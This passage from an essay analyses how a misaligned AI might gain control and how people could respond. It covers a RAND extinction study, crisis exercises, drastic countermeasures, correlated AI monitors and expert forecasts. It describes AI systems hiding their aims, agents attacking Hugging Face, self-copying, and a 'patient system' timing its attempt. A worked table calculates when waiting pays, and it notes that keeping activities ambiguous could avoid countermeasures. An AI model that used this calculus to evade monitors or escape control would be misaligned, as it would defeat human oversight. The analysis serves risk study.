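Timing affects how much of this anyone could build. A reader's comment on *The Problem*, an essay about the danger of superintelligence, points out that AI about as good as people at programming and computer security might exist for several years before anything far stronger. The stronger systems would then arrive in a very different world, where people might have built better defences or might already have given AI a great deal of authority.

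### Plans that need every step

The RAND study of extinction is the clearest example of a conjunctive assessment. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000. They also concluded that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

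Vermeer's team did find that a combination of diseases, or a huge release of certain industrial greenhouse gases, could in principle kill everyone. But the AI would fail unless it had four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without humans. The team thought the last survivors would be particularly difficult to kill, because the AI would have to find isolated communities after society had collapsed.

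Gaining control would involve only two of the four requirements. The aim is already assumed, and the system could rule over people while keeping them at work, so it would not have to manage without them. If each requirement had an independent 50 per cent chance of being met, needing two rather than four would raise the chance of meeting them all from about 6 to 25 per cent.

Existential Risk Observatory uses the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 to show that a conquest can take little killing. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. But the German army had already been fighting there for four days and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI system would need a comparable force, or people would have to believe that it had one.

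Several of these plans also depend on inventing new technology, and critics doubt that more intelligence would speed this up as much as the scenarios assume. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years without any obvious acceleration in progress. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first designs to large-scale production. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, mastered Go within days by playing against itself, but a scientist cannot learn how a new material behaves without making some and testing it.

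The number of papers is a poor measure of useful research, and politics and changing requirements account for some of the F-35's 15 years. The objection is still serious against any plan that needs a secret new weapon to work the first time, but it is much weaker against a plan that uses existing software, companies and weapons.

Bengio and colleagues also think loss of control would require several abilities at once. They list seven, including deception, persuasion, self-replication and awareness of being tested. In February 2026 they judged that no system could combine such abilities reliably, in sequence, over long periods in the real world. OpenAI's agents came closer in their attack on Hugging Face that July, but they did not have to persuade anyone or survive a determined attempt to remove them.

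Bengio and colleagues add that experts don't agree on which combination would be enough, and that the abilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well. Their report therefore supports treating the combining of abilities as a separate obstacle, but gives no basis for multiplying seven probabilities.

### How would people respond?

A failed attempt would warn everyone else. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, because civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and still break out quickly once rebels see a chance of winning.

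In 2026, AISI suspended its riskiest tests after its own incident, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown that autumn, but Congress had passed none of the major proposals to regulate advanced AI by early December. Governments can move faster when they don't need a new law. On 12 June, for example, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

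Responders also have to agree on what they are responding to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and spreading around the world.

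The participants' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and some responses ruled out others. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but to work closely with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI had done it. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, because private companies own most of them and employ most of the people who understand AI. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

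Each exercise lasted only two hours, and the designers had decided beforehand that the agents would spread widely, so the participants' pessimism is not evidence that a real outbreak would get that far. The confusion over blame is realistic, though, since OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack.

If an AI system did spread around the world, the remaining options for stopping it would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that a country might carry out quickly on its own: setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. Each might fail, and each could do enormous damage. Governments would hesitate to use them until the danger was undeniable, so a system that kept its activities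 ambiguous might never face them.

Less drastic uses of AI in defence would be more practical, but their value depends on the defenders making different mistakes. Suppose a company uses three AI monitors that each catch 70 per cent of attempted sabotage. If their mistakes are independent, only 2.7 per cent of attempts get past all three. If they are copies of one model with identical blind spots, 30 per cent get past, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Models from different developers would probably do better than copies, although they are trained on much of the same text and may share some weaknesses.

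### Would a patient system wait?

A system that expects to become more powerful has a good reason to wait. Cold Takes describes misaligned systems that mostly behave well while people build more of them and put them in charge of more work. Would-be rebels similarly avoid hopeless attacks until they can rise together. If this is right, a long period without takeover attempts would be weak evidence of safety. Any attempts people did see would tend to come from careless or impatient systems, and might teach defenders little about a careful one.

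But waiting is risky for the system too. Leading companies replace their best models every few months. A rival system with different aims might gain control first. Researchers might find the first system's hidden aims, or train them away without noticing them.

The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. Each year the system waits, its chance of success rises, but it may also lose its opportunity.

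| Years waited | Chance of success if it can still act | Overall chance, with a 20% yearly risk of losing the opportunity | Overall chance, with a 60% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| 2 | 40% | 26% | 6% |
| 3 | 60% | 31% | 4% |

With a 20 per cent yearly risk, the system does best to wait all three years. With a 60 per cent risk, it does best to act after one year, when it would still probably fail. Frequent replacement and regular searches for hidden aims could therefore push a system into acting while people can still stop it, although a failed attempt could do serious harm.

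Being replaced matters less to a misaligned system if the next model shares its aims. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* draws on Kokotajlo and colleagues to explain why an early misaligned system could not count on this. To build a successor that shared its aims, the system would have to secretly solve the alignment problem, which human researchers have not solved even when working openly. If it thought this too risky, it might flee instead of helping to build the next model.

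Developers may also keep a retired model rather than delete it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A system that trusted such a promise would have less to lose by waiting, but it could act again only if somebody chose to run it.

### Why forecasters disagree

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a structured forecasting project that tested whether better discussion would bring experts closer together. In 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated for eight weeks. The worried group were all specialists, many of them suggested by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

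At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. By the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

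The two sides also largely agreed on how capable AI would become. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

That 405-year gap largely reflects a disagreement about obstacles. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that many odd jobs would still need people. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute over catastrophe to four questions: how soon AI will far exceed people at everything relevant, how often it will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond.

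The two groups also disagreed about which outcome needs a long chain of events, so each applied the conjunctive calculation to the outcome the other expected. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right.

Evidence is unlikely to settle this soon. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best, whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down, was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Models have since copied themselves between weakly protected servers in laboratories, but nobody has shown one resisting a serious attempt to shut it down in the real world. The researchers also did not know how strongly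 the answers to their questions were correlated, which can matter as much as the answers, as the four-hurdle example shows.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts again in May and June 2026 and asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
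|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The speed of progress works like a hidden factor here, with faster progress raising the estimated risk by 2100 fivefold. Forecasters on both sides gave the same reason, that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one reached this scale. The survey is only indirect evidence about AI gaining control, because it would count a plague that terrorists made with AI's help but not a takeover in which few people died.

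Good forecasters have underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the sceptics' timelines, but someone can be wrong about how fast AI learns mathematics and still be right about how hard it is to replace power workers or deceive an army. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who make accurate predictions over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks from those who don't. Many of the tournament's questions will not have answers until 2030.
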